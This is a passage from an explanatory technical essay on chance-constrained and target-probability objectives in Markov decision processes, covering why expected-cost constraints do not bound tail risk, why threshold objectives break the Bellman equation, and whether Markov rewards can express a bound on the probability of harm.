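# Bounding the probability that a learned policy causes harm: what probability-threshold objectives can express and guarantee

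## What does it mean to bound the probability of harm?

A probability-threshold objective is an instruction to an automated decision-maker about how often things may go wrong. It can require the decision-maker to keep the chance of a harmful outcome below a stated number, or to make the chance of staying within a limit as large as possible. Most of the theory of sequential decision-making uses averages instead, as does most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. There the agent maximises its expected reward, averaged over all possible outcomes. Two behaviours can rank differently by average than by probability, and the difference matters most where failures are rare and severe.

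### The model and its two thresholds

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) allow the policy to depend on the whole past and to choose actions at random.

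A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one complete run of the agent. The rewards along it add up to the return, R. For runs with no fixed end, researchers usually discount rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that the infinite sum stays finite. Since the world's transitions are random, and the policy may be too, each policy has a distribution of returns and a distribution of harm.

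To measure harm, attach a cost c(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and add up the costs along the trajectory:

C = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

The cumulative cost C might represent money lost, minutes of outage or litres spilled. A trajectory counts as a failure if C exceeds the harm limit d. A policy meets the bound if its probability of producing a failure, p, is at most the allowed failure probability δ.

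People often confuse d with δ, since a phrase like "risk threshold" could mean either. The harm limit d is an amount, in the same units as C, that defines a failure. The allowed failure probability δ has no units and limits how often failures may happen. Suppose a grid operator requires that yearly outages total no more than 50 minutes in 99 out of 100 years. Then d is 50 minutes and δ is 0.01. If the operator cuts d to 25 minutes, a year with 30 minutes of outages, which used to be acceptable, becomes a failure. Cutting δ to 0.005 instead keeps the definition of a failure but allows failures only half as often.

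### Three objectives

The usual way to add safety to reinforcement learning is the expected-cost constraint:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Here E is the average over trajectories, and b is a cap on the average cost. We write b rather than d because individual trajectories may exceed this cap. An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained MDP.

The chance constraint limits a probability instead:

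maximise E[R] subject to P(C > d) ≤ δ

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require C to stay at or below d with probability at least 1 − δ, which is equivalent to requiring that C exceed d with probability at most δ.

The target-probability objective drops δ and the separate reward altogether:

maximise P(C ≤ d)

The agent now makes p as small as it can. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) states the corresponding objective for rewards, which is to maximise the probability that the total reaches a target, and gives the example of someone driving to the airport to catch a plane. Suppose the gate closes in 60 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 120 on the tenth, an average of 39, while the back road always takes 50. A driver who minimises expected time takes the motorway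 and misses one flight in ten, whereas one who maximises the chance of arriving within 60 minutes takes the back road.

When δ is so small that no policy satisfies P(C > d) ≤ δ, the constrained problem has no solution. Brázdil and colleagues then minimize the failure probability, as the target-probability objective does, and choose the policy with the best expected return among those that achieve the minimum.

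Harm is often an event that either happens or does not. Brázdil and colleagues mark certain states as failure states, which the agent never leaves, and define risk as the probability of ever reaching one. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, do much the same for a mission with a fixed number of actions. Their motivating case is an underwater vehicle that collects samples near obstacles and may wreck itself. In the notation above, we can assign a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else, leave the costs undiscounted, and set d = 0, so that C exceeds d exactly when the vehicle is lost. The probability bound then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint, as Ayton and Williams note, because a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has average p. Bounding the average therefore differs from bounding the probability only when harm comes in amounts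 and a trajectory fails by accumulating too much of it.

### Why an average does not control the tail

Suppose policy A always causes harm C = 1, while policy B causes C = 0 with probability 0.99 and C = 100 with probability 0.01. B's average harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as A's, so any cap on E[C] accepts both or rejects both. If the harm limit is d = 10, however, the failure probability P(C > d) is 0 for A and 1% for B, so a regulator who tolerates at most one failure in a thousand should accept A and reject B.

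Lu and Yi object to the standard formulation because constrained MDPs control safety only through expectations and do not directly limit the probability of overloads and other rare high-cost events. An older paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compared a cap on the average cost with the much stricter requirement that a run's cost per step stay below the limit with probability one. The two requirements are equivalent for certain classes of MDP, but for many nontrivial problems they allow different policies and have different optimal ones.

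An average does give some control over the tail, though, and Markov's inequality measures how much. If C is never negative and d is positive, then

P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C] / d

To see why, score each trajectory 1 if C ≥ d and 0 otherwise. The score never exceeds C/d, because C/d is at least 1 when C ≥ d and at least 0 otherwise. The average score, which is the probability that C ≥ d, therefore cannot exceed the average of C/d.

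With an average cost of 1 and d = 10, the inequality bounds the probability of a cost of 10 or more at 10%. The actual probabilities are far lower, at 0 for A and 1% for B. The average alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy that costs 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise also averages 1 and reaches the full 10%. At d = 100 the bound is 1%, which B attains.

The inequality can also be used to enforce a chance constraint through an average. If E[C] is capped at δ × d, the failure probability cannot exceed δ. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, the cap is 0.1, which is safe but very strict. It excludes B, whose failure probability is exactly the permitted 1%, and even A, which never fails. The problem gets worse as δ shrinks. At one failure in a million, the cap is 0.00001, and A's E[C] is 100,000 times that. A condition that is stricter than the chance constraint but easier to work with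 is called a safe approximation. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) constructs a family of them, each of which replaces the 0-or-1 score with a convex function that is never below it.

Finance has another name for the chance constraint. The value-at-risk (VaR) of a policy at level δ is the smallest cost level t for which P(C ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ; in other words, it is the cost that trajectories exceed with probability at most δ. A limit on VaR is the same thing as a chance constraint, and the proof takes two lines:

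- If P(C > d) ≤ δ, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, so d is one of the levels t in the definition, and the smallest such level is no larger: VaR ≤ d.
- If VaR ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ VaR) ≥ 1 − δ, so P(C > d) ≤ δ.

Nemirovski and Shapiro treat the equivalence as too obvious to prove, writing that the chance constraint "is nothing but" a VaR limit. It is still useful, because papers on risk-sensitive learning tend to use VaR where papers on planning use chance constraints. For policy B, the VaR at δ = 1% is 0, since 99% of trajectories have zero cost. At δ = 0.5%, it is 100. If the rare cost were a million instead of 100, the VaR at 1% would still be 0, but the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of trajectories, would increase.

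### Where the idea comes from

Judging a plan by its chance of disaster began in finance. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed that investors put safety first by choosing the portfolio with the smallest probability of a return below some disaster level. This is a target-probability objective, though it did not go by that name. The probability was awkward to work with. According to Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, the rule became usable through Chebyshev's bound, a relative of Markov's inequality that uses the variance as well as the mean. Safety-first investing therefore relied on a safe approximation from early on.

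The constraint form came from operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented it in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty, where the planner looks for decision rules rather than a single fixed plan. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described a method that permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits, and gave conditions under which the planner can replace the random problem with a deterministic one. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the chance constraint a compromise, because requiring a constraint to hold for every possible value of the uncertain data could be too costly or impossible.

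Early work showed interest in planning over time, but much of the later work dealt with one-time decisions. Brázdil and colleagues, like Ayton and Williams, cite a 1977 work by Rossman for the chance-constrained MDP, and several papers on targets and percentiles in MDPs followed in the 1990s. In *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993), White derived an equation for the policy that maximises the probability of a total discounted reward above a given level, and gave algorithms for finding that policy. Bouakiz and Kebir studied the same criterion in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision-processes* (1995), and Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) studied the version for long-run average reward. Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) used cost instead, with the objective being the probability that cumulative cost stays within a threshold set by the user. Hou, Yeoh and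 Varakantham revived their model in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2014), arguing that expected cost is the wrong objective for high-stakes planning. Xu and Mannor wrote in 2011 that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated the discounted case, although White had treated it in 1993.

Most work on safe reinforcement learning, which has to find a policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance, constrains expected cost. Lu and Yi attribute this to mathematical convenience. Their paper belongs to a smaller line of work that constrains the probability of harm and tries to learn a policy under that constraint.

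### What a failure-rate bound has to name

Suppose a company states that its software agent, which has access to customers' files, "causes data loss with probability below 0.1%". This resembles a chance constraint with δ = 0.001, but nobody could check it as written. A usable bound must specify four things.

Bounding the probability of harm requires, among other things, a definition of the harmful event. For example, someone has to decide whether data loss includes an overwritten draft, or a deleted file that a backup restores an hour later. In the notation above, they express the definition as a cost c and a limit d, or else as a list of failure states. The bound applies only to the event defined this way.

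The meaning of a bound also depends on the unit of exposure. Ayton and Williams use a mission of fixed length, while Lu and Yi use a whole discounted trajectory with no end. For the file agent, the unit might be a single command, a task or a year of service. If a task takes hundreds of commands, a bound of 0.1% per command is a far weaker guarantee than 0.1% per task.

The bound must also specify δ and its unit, but δ need not be constant. Ayton and Williams let the permitted failure probability rise with the mission's expected reward, because a low fixed limit keeps their vehicle away from the most interesting samples, while a high one lets it pass close to obstacles for almost no gain.

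The source of randomness over which the probability is taken is the easiest of the four to leave out. Lu and Yi label their probability with three sources: the world's transition probabilities, the policy and any random choices it makes, and the distribution of starting states. For the file agent, these correspond roughly to how the computer systems respond, how the agent samples its actions, and which tasks customers bring. If customers start to bring harder tasks, p can change even if the agent doesn't.

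People also use the same percentages to express a different kind of uncertainty. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied percentile criteria for MDPs whose parameters the designer has estimated from data and may have got wrong. Xu and Mannor illustrate the difference with many identical machines that share one unknown parameter. Suppose a thousand copies of the file agent each do one task. If the 0.1% comes from chance within each run, and the runs are independent, about one copy will lose data. If the 0.1% is instead the designer's doubt about a shared flaw that would make every copy fail, then most likely no copy loses data, but with probability 0.1% all thousand do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

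## Why is a threshold objective not a sum of rewards?

Planning algorithms for MDPs usually choose actions one step at a time using the Bellman equation, rather than comparing whole trajectories. The equation holds when the objective is an expected sum of rewards, but it generally fails when the objective is to keep a total below a limit.

### What the Bellman equation assumes

Take a run with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward that the agent can still collect from step t onwards if it is in state s. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so V is 0. For every earlier step,

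V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write the equation in nearly this form. An algorithm starts with the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards, reusing the values it has already computed. This is dynamic programming, and it saves a great deal of work. With 10 states and 20 steps there are only 200 values to compute, whereas there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of states.

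The shortcut works because past rewards don't affect which action is best. If the agent has already collected x, its expected total is x plus the expected future reward, and x is the same whichever action it takes next. An agent that has collected 5 and one that has lost 100 should therefore act identically if they are in the same state with the same number of steps left.

Now suppose that the agent wants to keep its cumulative cost C at or below the harm limit d, and that it has incurred a cost of x so far. It succeeds if the future cost is at most d − x, so the value of a plan is

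P(future cost ≤ d − x)

and x no longer drops out. Let d = 10, and suppose the agent can choose between a plan that costs 4 for certain and a gamble that costs nothing with probability 0.8 and 15 with probability 0.2. If the cost so far is 2, the certain plan always succeeds and the gamble fails one time in five. If the cost so far is 7, the certain plan always fails, while the gamble still succeeds four times in five. An agent that minimises expected cost would take the gamble in both cases, because it costs 3 on average.

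A sum counts every unit of cost equally, but in a threshold objective the effect of one more unit depends on the total so far. Suppose d = 10. At the end of a run, raising the total from 3 to 4 makes no difference, raising it from 10 to 11 turns a success into a failure, and raising it from 11 to 12 again makes no difference.

Other nonlinear objectives have the same problem. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which an agent collects two kinds of reward and wants to maximise the product of their totals. The agent can choose future rewards of either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, the first option is better, with a product of 1 rather than 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 rather than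 11.

The equation still holds for one family of nonlinear objectives. If the agent maximises the average of e^(λ × total) for some positive λ, the reward so far, x, can be separated from the future reward, y, because e^(λ(x + y)) = e^(λx) × e^(λy). The factor e^(λx) is positive and the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. Marthe and colleagues proved that, for undiscounted runs of fixed length, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the ordinary mean and exponential objectives of this kind. They also found that distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole distribution of returns from each state instead of just its average, doesn't enlarge this class, because knowing that distribution is not enough if the best action depends on the past.

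### A two-step example

The smallest demonstration comes from Xu and Mannor. An agent makes two moves and wants to finish with a total reward of at least 0. (To express this as a cost, reverse the signs and set d = 0.) The first move involves no choice, and gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Either way the agent arrives in the same state, s₁, where it must choose between two actions:

- Action a gives 0 for certain.
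- Action b gives +1 or −2 with equal probability.

The possible totals are as follows.

| First move | Total after a | Total after b |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 or −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 or −3 |

If the agent always chooses a, its total is 0 or more exactly when the first move gave +1, which has probability 0.5. If it always chooses b, the four possible totals are equally likely and two of them (+2 and 0) are at least 0, so the probability is again 0.5.

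Suppose instead that the agent chooses a after +1 and b after −1. After +1 it always succeeds, since a preserves the lead. After −1 it succeeds half the time, whereas with a it would always fail. The overall probability of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

No policy that depends only on the state can match this. Both first moves lead to s₁, so such a policy must choose a with the same probability q after either move. Its success probability is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q. Xu and Mannor prove more generally that randomising never helps to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Fixing the results of all the policy's coin flips in advance leaves a deterministic policy. The randomised policy's success probability is therefore a weighted average of the success probabilities of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The argument applies to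 policies that depend only on the state and the time, and to policies that use the whole history.

The policy that succeeds most often, with probability 0.75, has an expected total of −0.25, because the agent chooses b half the time and b loses half a point on average. Always choosing a gives an expected total of 0. An agent that maximised expected reward would never choose b.

The Bellman equation fails here because s₁ has no single value. The agent's best chance of success from s₁ is 1 if its total so far is +1, and 0.5 if the total is −1. State augmentation fixes this by splitting s₁ into two states, one for each total. Each state then has a definite value, and working backwards gives a success probability of 0.75 at the start. Xu and Mannor add the running total to the state and give a single reward of 1 at the end if the total has reached the target, which turns the target-probability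 objective into an ordinary expected sum of rewards.

Even an algorithm designed for thresholds can omit this step. Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, consider a robot that collects cans. When its battery is low, it can wait, which brings a reward of 0.4 per step, or search, which brings 0.9 but sometimes drains the battery, leading to a rescue and a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.8, searching has an expected return of 3.18 from the low-battery state. Waiting forever returns exactly 2, so it always exceeds a target below 2 and never exceeds a higher one. Corlay and Sibel's algorithm found the expected policy for targets of 1.8 and 2.2. However, it compares actions in every state against the original target, regardless of how much reward the agent has already received. In Xu and Mannor's example, this rule would select a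 after either first move, because a is certain to bring a *future* reward of at least 0, and the agent would succeed only half the time.

### When harm is a single event

The difficulty largely disappears if harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a vehicle hitting a rock. The failure probability p is then the average of a one-off penalty of 1 for entering a forbidden state, as in the previous section, so the objective is additive. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) is an early source for this reduction.

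The Bellman equation works here because the only relevant fact about the past is whether harm has already happened. If it has, nothing the agent does will change the outcome, and if it hasn't, the cost so far is 0. If entering the forbidden state ends the run, we can tell which is true from the current state.

Often, though, the run continues after the harm. A software agent might overwrite a customer's only copy of a file and go on to the next task, in a folder that shows no sign of the loss. The state then needs an extra variable, a flag that records whether harm has happened. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023), the flag starts at 1 if the system is in the safe set, changes to 0 when the system first leaves it, and stays at 0 even if the system returns. Its final value is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise,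 so the average final value is the probability of staying safe. Equivalently, we can apply a penalty of 1 when the flag changes.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method of which the flag is a special case. The agent gets enough memory to compute the objective so far, and its reward at each step is the change in the objective. If the objective is the largest number seen during the run, the agent remembers the largest number so far, and its reward is the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the number is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. Then the maximum is 1 if the agent ever enters a forbidden state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on the first entry and 0 on later ones.

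### Why repeated visits overstate the probability

A designer might leave out the flag and charge 1 for every step spent in a forbidden state. The expected cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], which is at least as large as the probability that any step is unsafe. The difference between them is

E[N] − P(N ≥ 1) = E[max(N − 1, 0)]

or the average number of unsafe steps after the first. If a vehicle enters an exclusion zone in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps each time, E[N] is 0.5, which is 50 times the failure probability.

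The expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is never less than the probability of a violation, so keeping E[N] at or below δ also keeps that probability at or below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) does this with a cost that, without discounting, amounts to requiring E[N] ≤ δ. This requirement can be much stricter than the chance constraint. The paper's humanoid robot acts 50 times a second, so if its body stays below the permitted height for half a second whenever it stumbles, each stumble produces 25 unsafe steps. With δ at 1%, the robot may then stumble in only one episode in 2,500, whereas the chance constraint would allow one in 100.

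Assigning each step its own share of δ doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities of being unsafe at each step still add up to E[N]. Wang and Gros (2022) say in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that a bound on a whole mission is hard to split into bounds on single steps because the steps are correlated. For example, a robot that is on the floor now will probably still be there a fiftieth of a second later. Schmid and colleagues note that approximations of this kind are especially conservative over long horizons.

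Capping the expected number of unsafe steps per run is a safe substitute for capping the probability of harm at δ only if the cap on unsafe steps is also no larger than δ. Expected-cost constraints often use a larger cap, and Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such a constraint may allow violations in every run. For example, if the cap is an average of one unsafe step per run, a policy could take exactly one unsafe step in every run and still comply.

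### Why discounting understates late harm

Discounting introduces an error in the opposite direction. If the agent first causes harm at step t, the discounted cost is γ^t instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, harm at step 10 counts as 0.90, harm at step 100 as 0.37, and harm at step 500 as 0.0066. The expected discounted cost therefore never exceeds the true failure probability and may be far below it.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy causes harm at step 10 with probability 1%, and another does so at step 500 with probability 50%. After discounting, these probabilities become about 0.009 and 0.003, so the second policy looks roughly three times safer although it is 50 times more likely to cause harm. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) discounts the rewards but not the risk.

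The discounted figure is the probability that harm occurs before the run ends, if the run has a 1% chance of ending at every step and so lasts about 100 steps on average. This is a reasonable measure for a system that stops at random, but it doesn't give the probability that a system operating for a fixed period causes harm in that period.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting can weaken a guarantee. They discount both the count of unsafe steps and the allowance for it, and show that the probability of a violation in a run of n steps is then at most δ × κ, where

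κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) / n

The worst case is a policy that does all its harm on the last step, where the discounted cost is smallest. For 500 steps and γ = 0.999, κ is about 1.3, so a nominal bound of 1% guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most 1.3%. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, and the guaranteed limit rises to 30%. A designer can restore the intended guarantee by dividing the allowance by κ, but this makes the constraint more conservative for policies whose failures come early.

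Removing the discount requires a run of finite length, at least for systems that never become perfectly safe, because Schmid and colleagues observe that the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. When the run has a fixed end, the best action may depend on the number of steps left, so the agent needs to know the time as well as the state.

### Why "at most δ" is not a reward

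Adding the right memory makes a failure probability additive, but a chance constraint also requires that probability to be no more than δ. The obvious approach is to charge a price λ for each failure and maximise

E[R] − λ × p

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary additive objective, but there may be no λ for which maximising it solves the constrained problem.

Suppose an agent has a cautious policy with expected reward 0 and no failures, and a bold policy with expected reward 10 and a 2% failure probability. Let the limit on failure probability, δ, be 1%. The best solution is to toss a fair coin at the start and follow the chosen policy for the whole run, which gives an expected reward of 5 and a failure probability of exactly 1%. If each failure instead subtracts a penalty λ from the reward, the bold policy has an expected value of 10 − 0.02λ and the cautious one still has 0. When λ is below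 500, the agent always chooses the bold policy and exceeds the limit. When λ is above 500, it always chooses the cautious policy and gets an expected reward of 0. At exactly 500 the two policies tie, so the coin toss is optimal, but always choosing the bold policy is also optimal even though it exceeds the limit.

Schmid and colleagues show that this is generally true of their problem, where the optimal policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies. Xu and Mannor also find that the best policy under a chance constraint may have to randomise, even though randomising never helps to maximise the probability itself.

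The limit also links parts of the problem that the Bellman equation treats separately. Suppose half of all runs offer the agent a shortcut with a 2% chance of causing harm, and the other half carry no risk. Taking the shortcut whenever it appears gives an overall failure probability of 1%, which satisfies δ = 1%. But reapplying the same limit once the shortcut has appeared forbids it, because 2% is more than 1%. Under the overall limit, whether the agent may take the shortcut therefore depends on how likely the harmless runs were, even though they are no longer possible. Similarly, the optimal policy in Geibel and Wysotzki's constrained problem depends on the agent's starting state.

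Non-additivity therefore has separate causes with different remedies. With a limit on an accumulated total, the effect of each added amount depends on the total so far, and the Bellman equation fails if the state doesn't record that total. For a single harmful event, the state needs only a flag showing whether the harm has happened, and only if the run continues afterwards. The condition "at most δ" applies to the policy's average over all possible runs, so recording more about any one run can't remove it. The table assumes undiscounted runs of fixed length, with the time included in the state.

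| Objective | Additive in the original state? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the probability of entering a forbidden state that ends the run | Yes | Nothing |
| Minimise the probability of ever entering a forbidden state, when the run continues afterwards | Not in general | A flag for past harm |
| Maximise P(C ≤ d) | Not in general | The cost so far |
| Maximise E[R] subject to P(C > d) ≤ δ | Not in general | The cost so far makes E[R] and P(C > d) expected sums, but the constraint remains |

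## Can any reward function express the bound?

A designer who wants to bound the probability of harm might hope to choose rewards so that a standard learning algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the bound. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Whether such a reward can enforce the bound depends partly on how we define "expressing" an objective with a reward function.

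### Two meanings of "express"

A reward function expresses a task in the weaker sense if the desired policy is optimal under it in one known environment. Almost any task passes this test. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that the designer can give a reward of 0 for every action the desired policy would take and −1 for every other action. This works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. However, the designer must already know the policy that the learning algorithm was meant to find.

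On the stronger meaning, the reward function must rank all policies correctly, giving one policy a higher expected return than another exactly when the objective prefers it. Skalse and Abate mainly use this meaning, because algorithms often can't find the best policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, and the 0-or-−1 reward does this badly. Suppose the ideal policy for a file agent neither renames nor deletes anything. A policy that needlessly renames ten files deviates ten times, while one that deletes a customer's only copy of a file deviates once, so the deleting policy gets the higher return.

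A designer may also want one reward function to work in every environment, since an agent might train in a simulator and then operate somewhere else.

One objection to requiring a complete ranking is that only the deployed policy matters. If a problem is small enough to solve exactly, a reward that misorders the two worst policies still gives the same result. Even when training is imperfect, the reward only has to order the policies that the algorithm is likely to find. Because a complete ranking is a stricter requirement, it is easier to prove that no reward function meets it, so such an impossibility result is weaker than it may sound. The results are more convincing when they also hold under the weaker meaning, as some of those below do.

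### Maximising the chance of staying within the limit

Can a new reward function make the return a nonlinear function of the old one? Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 greatly restricts the possibilities. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns from two reward functions with the same discount factor γ, where γ ≥ 0.5. Suppose that, for all conceivable trajectories x and y,

G₁(x) ≤ G₁(y) if and only if G₂(x) ≤ G₂(y)

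Then G₁ = b × G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b > 0. The only possible changes are therefore affine, so they can only rescale and shift the return. This rules out the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but in practice γ is usually at least 0.9.

The proof considers trajectories made up of two kinds of step, in any order. If γ is at least 0.5, the discounted share of the first kind can take any value from 0 to 1, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number in that range. Each return is a linear function of this share, and two linear functions that rank all these values in the same order can differ only in scale and shift.

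A threshold objective replaces the total with a step function, which is 1 if C ≤ d and 0 otherwise. Theorem 2 doesn't directly cover this case, because it requires the two returns to give the same order in both directions. The step function creates ties that the original total doesn't have. With d = 10, for example, it gives totals of 3 and 4 the same value, 1.

Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state (and on the time, if the run has a fixed end). But in Xu and Mannor's two-step example, such policies succeed with probability 0.5, while one that remembers the first reward succeeds with probability 0.75. Therefore, no reward function on the original state can rank the policy with memory strictly above all others. The argument also applies to the weaker meaning of "express" if the desired policy must be the only optimal one.

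Skalse and Abate compare only policies without memory, though, and in this example those all tie at 0.5, so a constant reward ranks them correctly. In a different example, no reward function correctly ranks even the policies without memory. Suppose an agent passes through three rooms, and in each it chooses between an action with cost 4 and one with cost 0. With d = 10, it fails only if it chooses the cost-4 action in all three rooms. Choosing that action only in the first room is as safe as never choosing it, so a correct reward function must give the same reward for both actions in that room. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms. But then choosing the cost-4 action in all three rooms brings the same return as never choosing it, even though it always leads to failure.

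Adding memory to the state removes the problem. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the new return can be any function of the old one in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so the state records the whole history. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not carry over to another. This objection is weak for a threshold, because adding the cost so far to the state, as in the previous section, requires a way to measure costs but no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

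Memory is enough because the target-probability objective is still an average over complete trajectories, each of which counts as 1 if C ≤ d and 0 otherwise. Economists would call this maximising expected utility with a step utility function. Conversely, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of any lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery.

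For example, suppose costs never exceed 20 and the harm limit is random, with every value between 0 and 20 equally likely. A trajectory with cost C then exceeds the limit with probability C/20, so the overall failure probability is E[C]/20. Minimising the expected cost is therefore the same as minimising the chance of exceeding this random limit. Xu and Mannor cite Castagnoli and Li Calzi's work to justify the target-probability objective. That work shows that the objective is coherent, but not that a designer should prefer a single sharp limit to a gradual one.

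### The axioms behind a reward function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a set of preferences amounts to maximising an expected utility. Here the preferences are between probability distributions over trajectories, and each policy produces one such distribution. Write X, Y and Z for three distributions, and qX + (1 − q)Z for the mixture that follows X with probability q and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

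- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** X is at least as good as Y exactly when qX + (1 − q)Z is at least as good as qY + (1 − q)Z, for every Z and every q strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then for some q between 0 and 1 the mixture qX + (1 − q)Z is exactly as good as Y.

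Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank the distributions by the average of some utility function on trajectories. This utility can depend on the whole history, so the axioms don't guarantee a Markov reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we insert the same step t before both X and Y. The preference between the two extended distributions must then be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between X and Y. In terms of utility,

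u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

The factor γ(t) must lie between 0 and 1, and it can depend on the step t but not on X or Y. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as an indifference between two mixtures, so that it doesn't assume a utility function in advance. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

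where h is the rest of the history. The utility of a trajectory is then a discounted sum of rewards, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

The target-probability objective satisfies the first four axioms because it is an expected utility, but it can violate the fifth. The previous section's choice between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble on 0 or 15, with d = 10, is an example. From a fresh start, the certain cost succeeds with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.8, a difference of +0.2. After a step that costs 7, the probabilities are 0 and 0.8, a difference of −0.8. The factor γ(t) would have to be −4, but under the fifth axiom an earlier step can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of a variance-penalised objective to the same axiom and note that augmenting the state can fix it.

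### Why the chance constraint is different

Adding memory doesn't make the chance constraint expressible. Skalse and Abate study an objective with two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a threshold c for the expected return from R₁. Policies that fall short of c are ranked by their expected return from R₁. Those that reach c rank above all of these and, among themselves, by their expected return from R₂. According to Corollary 5 of the paper, no single reward function gives this ranking, with three exceptions:

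- R₁ and R₂ rank all policies identically.
- No policy has an expected R₁ return above c.
- Every policy has an expected R₁ return of at least c.

In each of these cases, one reward function determines the whole ranking. The corollary follows from a more general theorem. If a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns, so can some weighted sum of the original rewards. Outside the exceptional cases, a rule that ranks policies by R₁ below the threshold and by R₂ above it matches no weighted sum.

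A limit on the probability of a single harmful event has this form. Let R₁ be −1 when the event first happens and 0 otherwise, and let R₂ be the ordinary reward. If the event has probability p, the expected R₁ return is −p, so setting c = −δ requires p ≤ δ. Skalse and Abate assume a discount, which would shrink the penalty for late harm. If runs have a fixed length and the state includes the time, the designer can cancel the discount by setting R₁ to −γ^(−t) when the event first happens at step t. For accumulated harm, we can add the cost so far to the state and treat the total cost C exceeding d as the event. The corollary then applies to the augmented state.

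The axioms show what goes wrong. Suppose that δ = 1% and an agent can be cautious, be bold or do nothing. It can also toss a fair coin at the start to choose between two of these.

| Choice | Expected reward | Failure probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 0% | Yes |
| Bold | 10 | 2% | No |
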